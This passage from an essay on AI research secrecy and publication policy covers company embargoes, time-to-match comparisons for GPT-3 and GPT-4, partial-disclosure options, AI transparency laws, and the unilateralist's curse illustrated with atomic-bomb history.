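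Google DeepMind later became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers under the new rules. Staff also said the company had held back unflattering findings about its Gemini model. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws. If the staff were right about Gemini, rules meant to protect trade secrets also kept evidence of a product's weaknesses from the public.

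By 2026 the leading American companies typically published long safety documents with each major model, but not enough detail to reproduce the model. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers continued to release weights and explain many of their methods. Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is compiled by academics, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the academics had also changed the criteria.

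Withholding does not seem to have slowed competitors much. The table compares how long they took to match GPT-3, whose design OpenAI described in detail, and GPT-4, whose design it mostly withheld.

| Model | First comparable rival | Comparable model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9 to 12 months (Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |

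The first competitors took slightly longer to match the secret model, but the first open model to match it arrived sooner. Companies were spending far more on AI by 2023, which should have shortened both delays, so withholding the recipe may have given OpenAI several extra months. Neither that nor its later secrecy about o1 gave it a lead of several years.

Current practice therefore deals with only part of the problem. Keeping methods secret may preserve some of a leader's head start. But companies still publish their scores and sell their products, and both attract investors and show rivals how far ahead or behind they are.

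### What outsiders lose

Secrecy keeps outside experts from making an AI system safer or more powerful. Bostrom accepts that these two effects could cancel out, but he gives two reasons why secrecy might hurt safety more. One is that outside criticism corrects self-deception, which is a particular risk in safety work. The other is that outsiders may be more willing to help with safety, which benefits everyone, than with performance, which earns the company more money.

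The second argument reverses if the developer is unusually careful and public-spirited, since opening the project would then let in less conscientious people. Bostrom adds that most groups will think they fit this description, whether or not they do. A company that cites its good intentions as a reason for secrecy should therefore be less confident in them.

Secrecy also makes developments harder to foresee. Bostrom thinks that governments and safety funders can learn most of what they need from information about plans and capabilities, without the technical details. But competitors read the same information. In 1939 the French paper gave the British government an early warning and also helped start the German programme.

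Secrecy also reduces trust. Bostrom suggests that developers could give one another a stake in their success by owning each other's shares or running joint projects, with a neutral third party to monitor progress. A secretive company can still promise to share its gains, but outsiders will find the promise harder to check.

Holloway's account of the atomic bomb suggests that openness between enemies might have limited benefits. In his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, he argues that President Truman should have told Stalin plainly in July 1945 that the United States was building an atomic bomb and that both countries would have to discuss how to handle it. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway and might have taken the news as a threat, but that frankness could have prevented some of the later bitterness. He once hoped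 such a gesture could have achieved more, but changed his mind while studying the Soviet programme.

Withholding research can also delay its benefits. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI would greatly reduce deaths, even a short delay matters a lot to people alive today. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would give the delay much less weight than a change in the risk of extinction, and so might withhold a paper that someone focused on people alive today would publish.

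### Holding back only part of a result

A developer can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because readers find it hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone. She suggested releasing the part of the code that defines a system's goals and withholding the part that makes it good at achieving them. Modern language models don't divide so neatly, but companies do something similar when they publish the principles they want a model to follow and keep the training recipe secret.

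*Delay* is the easiest option to reverse. A six-month embargo like the one reported at DeepMind could matter when open models trail closed ones by about four months. But if a competitor finds the method in that time, the authors lose credit and the delay protects no one's lead. Breit's dated manuscripts solved the credit problem. Szilard also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had the most to lose.

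*Omitting the method* while announcing the result also protects the lead. But the announcement may increase hype, and rivals still learn from it that the goal is possible.

*Structured access* lets people use a model through the developer's own computers without giving them its weights. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user or change the model if someone finds a flaw. This mainly prevents misuse, but it also avoids spreading thousands of copies of a flawed model that the developer can't recall. It affects races less, because competitors can still see how good the product is and may train on its outputs. Outside researchers also learn less than they would from the weights, unless the developer gives them special access to the model's internals.

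*Private reports* to a rival or a government institute can warn the people who need to act without exciting investors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If such a report shows a rival that it is behind, it carries the same competitive hazards as other shared evaluations. A report to one government could also worry another government that learns of it but can't read it. Somebody also has to decide who receives the reports. Bostrom contrasts people who would trust experts with the decision with people who think the whole public should take part because the experts may serve their own interests.

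*Review before publication* can deal with any of these dangers if the reviewers ask about them. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, published six recommendations for responsible publication. It wanted researchers to describe the possible harms of their work, managers to review those harms early in a project, and conferences to review risky papers separately. Early review makes sense because authors find it hard to give up a finished paper. Szilard, for example, had to ask Anderson to withdraw a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. The recommendations cover harm in general, and reviewers might think only of misuse unless someone asks them about competition. Companies can also avoid a conference's review by posting results on their own websites.

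| Option | Pathway it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Loss of a leader's head start | Independent discovery |
| Omitting the method | Loss of a leader's head start | Hype and alarmed rivals |
| Structured access | Misuse and copies of a flawed model | Competition over products |
| Private reports | Hype and public alarm | Rivalry among those who see or suspect the reports |
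| Review | Whichever dangers the reviewers consider | Results published elsewhere |

Outsiders can hardly tell how much a company is really sharing, a problem that Krakovna raises and that applies to all of these approaches. She proposed that the leading developers agree on joint guidelines. If no one can check compliance, a careful company might delay its papers while a competitor secretly ignores the guidelines.

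### What transparency laws require

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, mostly about safety. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Its signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Race effects are not on the list, although a developer could add them.

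California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must do one of several listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A release that made other companies hurry would not fit this definition, even if one of them later caused such an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

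None of the three laws makes a developer assess how its release might affect competitors, but they may still reduce race pressure somewhat. Each applies the same duties to rival companies above its thresholds, so a company gains less by skipping them. The disclosures they require are mostly about precautions, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this kind of disclosure could encourage rivals to slow down. The laws also let companies keep training methods private, and California allows developers to redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

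California's law leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks. A company could include a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards when a rival does, and it would comply as long as it published and followed the clause. The law would then make a race to the bottom public without preventing it.

### When the most optimistic researcher decides

Joliot's group could end the secrecy plan alone, and when several researchers independently discover the same AI method, any one of them can similarly end its secrecy by publishing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the member who judges it most favourably, and that person is more likely than the others to have overestimated its value.

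Suppose five researchers have each found a method that would be harmful to publish. Each studies the question honestly and has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If they err independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 67%, more than three times any one researcher's chance of making the mistake. With ten researchers, it would be about 89%.

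Real researchers don't err independently, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance of release would fall back to 20%. Joliot, Fermi and Bohr all believed that a bomb was many years away, so asking more physicists in 1939 might not have corrected that belief.

Letting any one researcher block publication would cause the opposite problem. Suppose each of the five also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous. The table shows what happens under three rules.

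| Who must think publication is safe | Harmful paper comes out | Harmless paper stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote makes both mistakes unlikely. If the harm would be much worse than the loss of a useful paper, the group might require four votes to publish instead of three. But the researchers have to know about one another to vote, and companies working in secret don't know who else has made the same discovery. Secrecy can therefore make the curse worse, which is an argument for a trusted body that could hear from each company privately.

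A researcher who can't arrange a vote can still ask what most well-informed colleagues would decide, and hold back if they would.

Fermi accepted a rule of this kind in March 1939. He thought keeping results secret was wrong, but when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he said that they lived in a democracy and he would abide by the majority.
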